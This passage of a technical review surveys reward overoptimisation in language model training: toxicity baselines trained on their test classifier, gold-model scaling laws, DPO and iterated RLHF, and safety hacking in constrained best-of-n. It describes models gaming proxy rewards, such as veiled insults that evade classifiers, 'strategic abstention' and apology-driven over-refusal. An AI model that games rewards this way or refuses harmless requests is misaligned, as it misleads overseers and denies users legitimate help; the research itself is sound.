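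LinEAS replaces each chosen activation z with ωz + b. It learns the scale ω and shift b to make the activations on toxic sentences look like those on harmless ones. To measure the mismatch for one activation, the program sorts its values on each set of sentences and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. If the toxic sentences give 1, 3 and 8 and the harmless ones 0, 2 and 4, the mismatch is (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. Multiplying the toxic values by 0.54 and subtracting 0.15 reduces it to about 0.15.

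Training minimises the sum of these mismatches over all layers at once, so each adjustment accounts for the others. Two older methods, ITI-C and Lin-AcT, fit each layer separately, which is faster but can cause unintended shifts in later layers. None of the three methods uses a classifier to score the model's output.

### Two references trained on the test classifier

Rodríguez and colleagues graded every method with an open toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model often adapted for classification. They applied it to completions of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and 2,546 from the harder Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) set. They measured utility by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU.

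The reference method, LRTC-RL, uses PPO to train a small LoRA adapter on the same training sentences as LinEAS, with the RoBERTa classifier as the reward. Training does not use the test prompts, so the only extra information comes from the classifier's scores. But LRTC-RL uses more compute than LinEAS and trains about three to eight times as many parameters.

Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), has a chapter on LinEAS and reports a different reference called LoFIT-RL. LoFIT-RL learns from the same classifier but replaces the LoRA adapter with localised fine-tuning, which adjusts the outputs of selected attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The table gives the results of training on 32 sentences of each kind.

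| Model | Method | Flagged on RTP (%) | Flagged on TET (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Untouched | 3.00 | 23.09 | 13.67 | 60.95 |
| | LinEAS | 1.07 | 12.70 | 14.10 | 59.97 |
| | LRTC-RL | 1.07 | 7.94 | 13.70 | 60.78 |
| | LoFIT-RL | 0.37 | 4.36 | 14.12 | 59.74 |
| Gemma2-2B | Untouched | 4.00 | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.03 |
| | LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.02 | 15.46 | 52.22 |
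| | LRTC-RL | 0.83 | 3.47 | 15.38 | 52.56 |
| | LoFIT-RL | 0.40 | 1.76 | 15.43 | 52.17 |
| Qwen-7B | Untouched | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| | LinEAS | 1.88 | 15.39 | 10.83 | 73.56 |
| | LRTC-RL | 1.30 | 6.59 | 10.68 | 74.08 |
| | LoFIT-RL | 1.10 | 7.11 | 10.91 | 73.87 |

On RTP, LinEAS ties with LRTC-RL on Qwen-1.5B and does slightly better on Gemma2-2B. But a rate of 1.07% is only about 11 outputs in 1,000, and on Qwen-1.5B the standard deviation between runs was at least 0.4 points for both methods. TET separates the methods better because it provokes far more toxic output. On TET, LinEAS achieved 69% of LRTC-RL's improvement on Qwen-1.5B, 94% on Gemma2-2B and 53% on Qwen-7B. The corresponding shares of LoFIT-RL's improvement are 55%, 81% and 54%.

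The choice of reference therefore affects how good LinEAS looks. Rodríguez and colleagues first described it as often on par with LRTC-RL. In *LinEAS*, the 2025 conference version, they call it competitive with oracle-dependent methods. Maiorca says that it matches LoFIT-RL in utility but removes less toxicity.

LinEAS and LoFIT-RL are the fairest comparison in the table because their perplexities are within 0.1 of each other on every model. Supervision from the classifier helped LoFIT-RL a lot. On every model, the classifier flagged less than half as many TET outputs from LoFIT-RL as from LinEAS, and the two methods' MMLU scores differed by no more than 0.3 points.

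Part of that benefit may come from the classifier's training data rather than from training on the test score. Any good toxicity classifier has learned from far more than 64 labelled texts, so a reference model trained with one as its reward would probably beat LinEAS even if another classifier graded the outputs. Separating the two effects would require repeating the PPO run with a different toxicity classifier as the reward, which neither publication reports.

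### What the references cost

The reference models lost little general ability. Compared with the untouched models, LRTC-RL lowered MMLU scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three models in the table, and LoFIT-RL lowered them by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Meng and colleagues' simpler policy-gradient run lowered Llama-7B's score by 1.5 points.

The rise in perplexity is small partly because Rodríguez and colleagues searched over PPO settings and kept those with the lowest toxicity at a perplexity close to LinEAS's. This means they would have discarded a run that badly damaged the model. They did not use MMLU to choose the settings, so the small loss on MMLU is better evidence that PPO did little harm to general ability. Both results come from PPO with perplexity monitored, and a run without that check could do more harm.

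They also repeated the experiment with 1,024 sentences of each kind and new PPO settings. The next table shows the percentage of TET outputs that the classifier flagged.

| Model | Untouched | LRTC-RL, 32 | LRTC-RL, 1,024 | LinEAS, 32 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.09 | 7.94 | 3.93 | 12.70 | 12.56 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.39 | 3.47 | 1.68 | 4.02 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.62 | 5.07 | 1.95 | 12.09 | 9.49 |
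| Qwen-7B | 25.16 | 6.59 | 5.28 | 15.39 | 13.92 |

The extra sentences cut LRTC-RL's toxicity rate by half or more on three of the four models. They helped LinEAS much less, and hardly at all on Qwen-1.5B. LRTC-RL's perplexity rose, ending 0.2 to 1.0 above the untouched model's, and its MMLU scores ended 0.3 to 1.0 points below the untouched model's. The largest MMLU loss, on DeepSeek-7B, was less than twice the standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence that stronger detoxification causes a greater loss of knowledge.

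Training on 32 sentences took 5,940 seconds for LRTC-RL, 564 for LinEAS, 16 for Lin-AcT and 4 for ITI-C. LoFIT-RL was slower still, and Maiorca reports that it took 27,300 seconds (about seven and a half hours) on Qwen-7B, compared with 500 for LinEAS on the same hardware. A developer who has no suitable classifier, or only a few minutes of computing time, may reasonably choose LinEAS despite its higher toxicity.

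### Why the reference is not a strict bound

A model that writes nothing has a toxicity rate of zero, so toxicity alone is not enough to judge a method. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), one of the methods in the comparison, adds the average difference between harmless and toxic activations to the model's own activations. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied it to every layer of DeepSeek-7B, the classifier flagged only 0.07% of outputs on RTP and 0.33% on TET, compared with 1.97% and 5.07% for LRTC-RL. But perplexity rose from 8.49 to more than 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48% to 23%, slightly below chance.

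CAA also beat LRTC-RL on TET for Qwen-1.5B and Gemma2-2B, but it lowered their MMLU scores by 23 and 26 points. Rodríguez and colleagues treat such results as invalid because random sentences are not toxic. Maiorca adds that CAA was designed for matched pairs of sentences, which toxicity data do not provide, so this is not a fair test of its intended use.

A meaningful bound therefore needs a minimum level of utility. Let T*(u) be the lowest toxicity rate of any possible model whose utility is at least u. A reference with utility u and toxicity rate T_ref proves that

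T*(u) ≤ T_ref

At least this much improvement is attainable. A strict upper bound would require proof that no model with the same utility can do better, and a single training run cannot provide that.

LRTC-RL may not be close to the limit, for several reasons. Its perplexity on Qwen-1.5B was 13.70, against 14.10 for LinEAS, so PPO might have removed more toxicity if its perplexity had been allowed to rise to the same level. LoFIT-RL reached lower toxicity than LRTC-RL on Qwen-1.5B and Gemma2-2B, though LRTC-RL did slightly better on TET for Qwen-7B. Training can also fail. When Maiorca varied the amount of data for Qwen-7B with the settings fixed, LoFIT-RL diverged above 128 sentences, while LinEAS remained stable up to 1,024.

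Even a method that needs very few resources can match the reference. ITI-C with 1,024 sentences had a flagged rate of 0.30% on RTP for Gemma2-2B, compared with 0.50% for LRTC-RL. The difference is two outputs per thousand, which is smaller than the standard deviation of LRTC-RL's result, and LRTC-RL did better on TET, with 1.68% against 2.68%. But ITI-C also had a lower perplexity, 14.65 against 15.78, and its MMLU score was only 0.4 points lower. The reference is therefore not the limit of what is possible at that level of utility.

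The low-compute methods also had an advantage, though a smaller one. Rodríguez and colleagues tried each method on different types of layer and reported the type that worked best overall on the same two toxicity tests. For LinEAS on Gemma2-2B, the other layer type gave 2.10% on RTP instead of 0.73%, and 8.78% on TET instead of 4.02%. They made one choice per method for all the models, which limits the benefit. Even so, this choice changed LinEAS's result on Gemma2-2B by much more than the gap between LinEAS and LRTC-RL.

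### Errors that a shared classifier hides

When the same classifier supplies the reward and the test score, any toxic text that it wrongly passes is rewarded in training and counted as a success in the test. Suppose that 250 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic and that the classifier flags 200 of them. Training makes 120 of those 200 harmless and turns another 30 into veiled insults that the classifier misses. The classifier now flags 50 outputs, a fall of 75%, but 130 outputs are still toxic, a fall of only 48%.

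We can't tell whether anything like this happened to LRTC-RL or LoFIT-RL, because the RoBERTa classifier provided all the toxicity scores. The utility tests, MMLU and Wikipedia perplexity, don't help much because they measure how the model handles text that people wrote. A model that answered every provocative prompt with the same polite sentence could still do well on them. The perplexity and variety of the model's own outputs would have been more informative.

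Maiorca reports a study in which people compared continuations from different methods and preferred LinEAS in 57.7% of cases, Lin-AcT in 18.4% and ITI in 11.7%. The remaining option was the unmodified model. The study covered general perceived quality and left out LoFIT-RL, so the upper-bound references have no human ratings.

The test provides some protection against overfitting, because the reference models were trained on a few dozen Jigsaw sentences and tested on thousands of prompts from two other collections. On one of these, TET, LRTC-RL still cut the flagged rate by 66% to 74%, so what the models learned was not limited to their training prompts.

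### How large the advantage might be

We can make a rough estimate by comparing two papers that ran PPO and Quark on GPT-2-large and used the same 10,000-prompt test. Lu and colleagues used Perspective for both the reward and the test. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, trained a separate classifier for the reward and used Perspective only for the test.

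| Algorithm | Reward | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic output in 25 | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | Perspective | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| PPO | Separate classifier | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 |
| Quark | Perspective | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| Quark | Separate classifier | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 |

With the separate classifier as the reward, the chance of a toxic output was about three times as high as with Perspective for both algorithms, but PPO still achieved 82% of the reduction it had achieved with Perspective, and Quark 83%. If LRTC-RL's improvement on Qwen-1.5B shrank by the same proportion, its rate on TET would be about 10.7%, still below LinEAS's 12.7%.

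Other differences between the papers could account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues' runs had worse perplexity as well as higher toxicity. A different reward might cause both, but so might less careful tuning or a different way of sampling text. Jigsaw may also have changed Perspective between the two sets of tests. Comparing the baselines would not show this, because both papers took their figures for unmodified GPT-2 from earlier work. Another change that made Perspective label less text as toxic, like the one Hartmann and colleagues cite, would have narrowed the gap.

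The papers' sentiment experiments are a useful check because they repeat the contrast with a fixed, publicly available test classifier. Lu and colleagues used this classifier for both reward and testing, while Li and colleagues trained their own scorer for the reward. Quark's success rate at turning negative prompts into positive text was 46.6% with the test classifier as the reward and 47.3% with the separate scorer. In the opposite direction, the figures were 72.5% and 70.5%. Rewarding with the test classifier gave almost no advantage here, yet perplexity was again higher in Li and colleagues' runs, which suggests a general difference between the two sets of experiments. The PPO rows are less useful because two of the four success rates are identical in the two papers to the second decimal place and may be copies.

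Li and colleagues' reward classifier and Faal and colleagues' were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so neither is independent of Perspective. A classifier with independent training data might agree with Perspective less often, which would make the advantage of training on the test classifier larger. But Faal and colleagues' results show that a very large drop in toxicity is possible without access to the test classifier. On this evidence, the advantage in the rate of toxic outputs could be anything from negligible to a factor of three.

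### A decline that a separate test revealed

PPO and Quark are only baselines in Li and colleagues' paper, whose main subject is an algorithm called TOLE. Most detoxification methods give one score to a whole text, so a single insult can lower the probability of every word around it. TOLE scores each token by how much it changes the classifier's opinion:

r = f(P(c | text with the token) − P(c | text before it))

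P(c | text) is the classifier's probability that the text has the wanted property c, and f maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. If a word lowers the probability of "non-toxic" from 0.95 to 0.60, its reward is 0.41, while a word that leaves the probability unchanged gets 0.50.

Li and colleagues were concerned that training on exact scores would make the model overfit to the classifier. They therefore sorted the rewards into a few intervals and added random noise to each reward while keeping it inside its interval. The model can still learn which tokens are much better than others, but it can't optimise for small differences in the score.

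They tested the idea on sentiment by also training on the raw scores. As training continued, the raw-score model became less accurate and its text less varied. Accuracy was measured with a different classifier from the one used as the reward, so the decline is consistent with overoptimisation. The reward classifier's scores might have kept rising over the same period, in which case using them to evaluate the reference would have shown steady improvement.

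TOLE with noise and intervals lowered the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples to 0.105, with an output perplexity of 15.45. Both results were better than those of the paper's own PPO and Quark runs. Five students rated TOLE's text 8.2 out of 10 for being polite and respectful, against 7.9 for Quark, and rated the two equally for relevance and fluency. The differences are small, but the students and Perspective ranked the two methods in the same order.

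### What a sound reference should report

The reference and the low-compute method should first be compared at equal utility. One training run gives one combination of toxicity and perplexity, usually at a different perplexity from the low-compute method's. Several runs with different KL coefficients would give a curve, from which readers could find the reference's toxicity at the same perplexity or MMLU score as the low-compute method. The curve should also include a measure of the outputs themselves, such as the proportion of distinct n-grams.

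Scoring the outputs with a second classifier, preferably one trained on unrelated data, would show how much of the gain depends on the first classifier's errors. On Qwen-1.5B, LRTC-RL lowered the flagged rate on TET by 66%. If the second classifier showed a fall of 60%, exploitation of those errors would be a minor concern, but a fall of 30% would mean that the reference greatly overstates what is attainable. The same check would be informative for LinEAS, which never trained on either classifier's scores.

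Human raters can find toxicity that both classifiers miss, but only if the sample contains enough of it. At the rates in the table for Qwen-1.5B, 500 RTP outputs would include about two flagged texts from LoFIT-RL and five from LinEAS, too few to compare. The same number of TET outputs would include about 22 and 64. Raters should read the outputs that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged, because the passed ones would include veiled insults.

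The reference should also appear beside a best-of-n line, which shows how far the test classifier can lower the flagged rate without any training. If the classifier picks the least toxic of n outputs, the result is flagged only when all n are. For a prompt on which the classifier flags a fraction p of outputs, this happens with probability pⁿ. If p were 23% on every TET prompt, as it is on average for Qwen-1.5B, four samples would lower the flagged rate to 0.3%, far below either reference. If the toxic outputs were spread evenly over only half the prompts, the rate would be 2.3%, and over a quarter of them, 18%. The actual rate depends on how toxic outputs are distributed across prompts, which neither publication reports.

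Choosing the best of four samples changes the output distribution by at most 0.64 nats and leaves the model unchanged, but it requires generating four times as much text for every answer. If the test classifier flags more outputs from the PPO reference than from best-of-four sampling, PPO has not reached the limit of what its reward makes possible. The second classifier and the human raters would need to judge the best-of-n outputs too.

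## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The detoxification experiments rarely show when further training starts to do harm. Finding that point would require people to rate thousands of outputs from many stages of a run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. Their experiments at OpenAI gave the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models, and many later studies reuse the design.

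### The gold-model design

OpenAI had already trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues defined this model's score as the true reward and called it the "gold" model. The experiment then ran in four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the program marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were for testing.
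3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences. They were the proxies.
4. PPO or best-of-n optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on training.

The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, the difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means an improvement of half a standard deviation over the starting policy's average.

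As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### The fitted laws

Let d = √KL, with the starting policy as the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

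Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0 gives d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0 gives d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β times that distance. Beyond the peak, both curves eventually fall below zero, where the optimised policy is worse than the initial policy. Best-of-n reaches zero at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at e² (about 7.4) times.

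The table works through the reinforcement-learning law with invented values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 12.25 | −0.01 |

The peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL divergence of 20 nats. The curve is quite flat there, so stopping at half or twice the ideal KL loses less than a tenth of the gain. Stopping at five times the ideal KL loses more than half of it.

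For best-of-n, suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.15. The gold score then peaks at 0.60 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 samples. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples would lower the score to 0.40.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning law is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the infinite slope but made the law's predictions at high KL worse.

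The two laws can't be compared at equal KL, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same degree of overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55.

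With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.655, compared with 0.684 for four passes over 2,000 and 0.693 for guessing.

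*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found an effect in the same direction with newer models. Its gold model was based on Llama3-8B and its proxy on the much smaller TinyLlama. Overoptimisation under PPO began earlier when the proxy was trained on the smaller of two data sets. Gao and colleagues did not fit an explicit law for data size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to fill this gap by relating the amount of preference data to a KL budget.

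Policy size made less difference than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. Because the experiment compared only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much larger models.

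### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty. A penalised run settled at some KL, where its gold score was about the same as an unpenalised run's at that KL. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It could keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but it did not raise the peak.

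The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

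The finding is compatible with the collapse that Faal and colleagues saw when they removed the penalty from PPO, because a run with neither a penalty nor early stopping can go far past its peak. The experiment measured only the gold score, so a penalty might still protect abilities that the gold model does not measure.

### A puzzle with an exact answer

The gold score may instead have fallen because PPO damages a model if it runs for long enough, whatever the reward. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the control experiment that can distinguish these explanations, using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. The model receives N numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target K. To make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, it could write 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24. A correct solution earns 1, valid arithmetic that misses the target earns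 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

The policy was a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. When it was trained with PPO on the exact reward, its accuracy kept improving, both on familiar kinds of puzzle and on combinations of N and K absent from training. With a learned reward model, accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. The decline therefore came from the learned reward and not from PPO alone.

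The reward model had done well in an earlier test on familiar kinds of puzzle. When Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the best of five answers from the starting model, 60.0% of its picks were correct, compared with 61.9% for the exact checker. It did much worse on unfamiliar puzzles, where 12.7% of its picks from 20 answers were correct, compared with 26.9% for the checker. During PPO, the policy moved towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

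A KL penalty did not solve the problem. A strong one stopped the model from learning, and a weak one still allowed the decline. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result, although the model is tiny and the task is very different from ordinary conversation.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on people's preferences. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

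−log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π0(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π0(l|x)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This raises the probability of w relative to l, and β controls how far the policy may drift from the reference model π0. Two variants, IPO and SLiC, apply different loss functions to the same difference.

Overoptimisation appears even with these methods, which have no separate scorer to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each algorithm. Their true reward was the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose limits on drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter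 models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain why they began to decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

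The largest model overoptimised much less than the smallest, which drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once. Under IPO, the largest showed little or no overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit from a larger policy. The results probably differ because direct alignment uses one network as both the policy and an implicit reward model. A larger network is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation in the earlier experiments.

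Later work has also cast doubt on whether a proxy's validation accuracy predicts how well it will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust. But for models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward classified preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models did better than simpler reward models in validation, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train a policy.

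### Exploits in newer training set-ups

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer kind of reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. On medical prompts from outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

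An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the best response from a larger sample does no harm.

Performance can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on a legal reasoning task with known answers. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. The responses had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The model earned reward without committing to an answer, an exploit the paper calls "strategic abstention".

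The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, which seems far too small for such a change. But training software often logs KL per token. If it did so here, the total for a 400-token response would be about 3 nats.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a case more directly relevant to safety training, in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. They present this as a single illustration without measurements, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. But many refusals open with an apology, so a safety reward with the same fault would favour refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

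Huang and colleagues' remedy, R2M, keeps updating a small part of the reward model during training and gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as input. In one set-up with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The updated reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy did better than it did with a fixed reward model, even though it moved further from its starting point.

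### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, four rounds that together cover d = 10 would give a score of 3.17 instead of 0.39. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing both assumptions to later work.

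The gains from iterated RLHF appear more modest in practice. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the original policy. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they used.

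The most reliable method restarted the policy each round and trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier, and the average gold score did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds because the policy failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the policy's weights with those of its starting point, which helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

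*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining the reward model can even make matters worse, because the policy produces the data for the retraining. If the policy has found a type of response that the reward model overrates, it produces more responses of that type, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. The paper calls this spiral alignment collapse.

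Their analysis compares ordinary training with a policy that takes the next retraining into account. Such a policy would maximise

r(x,y) + ⟨g, I(x,y)⟩

Here I(x,y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters caused by adding response y to its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. When the reward model overrates a response, retraining on an accurate label tends to lower its score, so the second term penalises that response. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of this term, which ordinary training leaves out.

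In a simulation with a known optimum, the ordinary policy first approached it and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger reward model could help substantially even without the correction.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, with a frozen Llama model of the same size supplying the "true" preferences. Another model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The corrected policy won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121. But this version consulted the source of true preferences when choosing responses, which would be expensive if the preferences came from people. A version that didn't do this won 242, lost 201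 and tied 374. Both comparisons are between two trained models, so they don't show whether ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was at the start.

### Where the gold model falls short

A gold model also makes mistakes. One of Gao and colleagues' test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" and got a gold score of 0.55, so the experiment counted a wrong answer as better than the correct one.

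The design may understate the damage that people would see. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlations between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real settings. Errors that the models share would stay hidden, as they do when one toxicity classifier supplies both the reward and the test score. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human labellers disagree and make mistakes. The design could also overstate the damage, since a gold model might underrate good responses that differ from its training data.

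The gold score is also a poor measure of forgetting, because it averages over a broad set of instructions, and few of them may depend on any one ability.

### Tests that involve safety

Nearly all of these experiments reward general helpfulness, good summaries or correct answers. Rafailov and colleagues report similar curves on Anthropic's preference data, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, but do not isolate harmlessness. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would use a large toxicity classifier as the gold model, train small classifiers on its labels and run PPO against them well past the peak.

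The result is hard to predict from the general experiments, because safety scorers make errors of their own. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) examined a cost model, trained partly on pairwise comparisons to score how harmful a response is. When both responses in a pair were harmless, training still forced the model to rate one as more harmful. The cost model also heavily penalised certain terms regardless of context. Optimising a policy against these errors would push it towards needless caution, which a gold model that measured only harm would not detect.

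The closest existing test uses best-of-n. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied a common arrangement in which a safety classifier removes the responses it flags as unsafe and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. Some unsafe responses pass the filter. If the reward model scores them highly, drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will be chosen. For example, if 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the chance of returning one is 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

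The experiment used 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark stood in for the true safety judgement. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The samples and the filter's decisions were identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the responses that passed.

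In the Beaver runs, the proxy reward rose while a reward that also took safety into account, scored by GPT-5-mini, got worse. This overoptimisation made responses less safe within about 4.5 nats of the original model. The Skywork result shows that a suitable reward model can prevent this loss of safety, at least up to 256 samples. Neither result involves training, however, and a policy trained against Beaver could move much further towards the unsafe responses that Beaver scores highly.

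## What mathematical models predict about further optimisation

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to data, so the curves describe the rise and fall of the true reward but don't explain it. To build a mathematical model, researchers make assumptions about the proxy's errors and derive the effect of further optimisation. Some models predict a decline in the true reward and others only diminishing returns, depending mostly on which responses the proxy overrates.

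### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, KL-penalised training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)]

where the probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

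r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π0(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

So log π(y) equals log π0(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the optimal policy that Lambert describes:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Any other policy π scores lower than π* on the penalised objective, by exactly β times the KL divergence of π from π*, so there is only one optimum.

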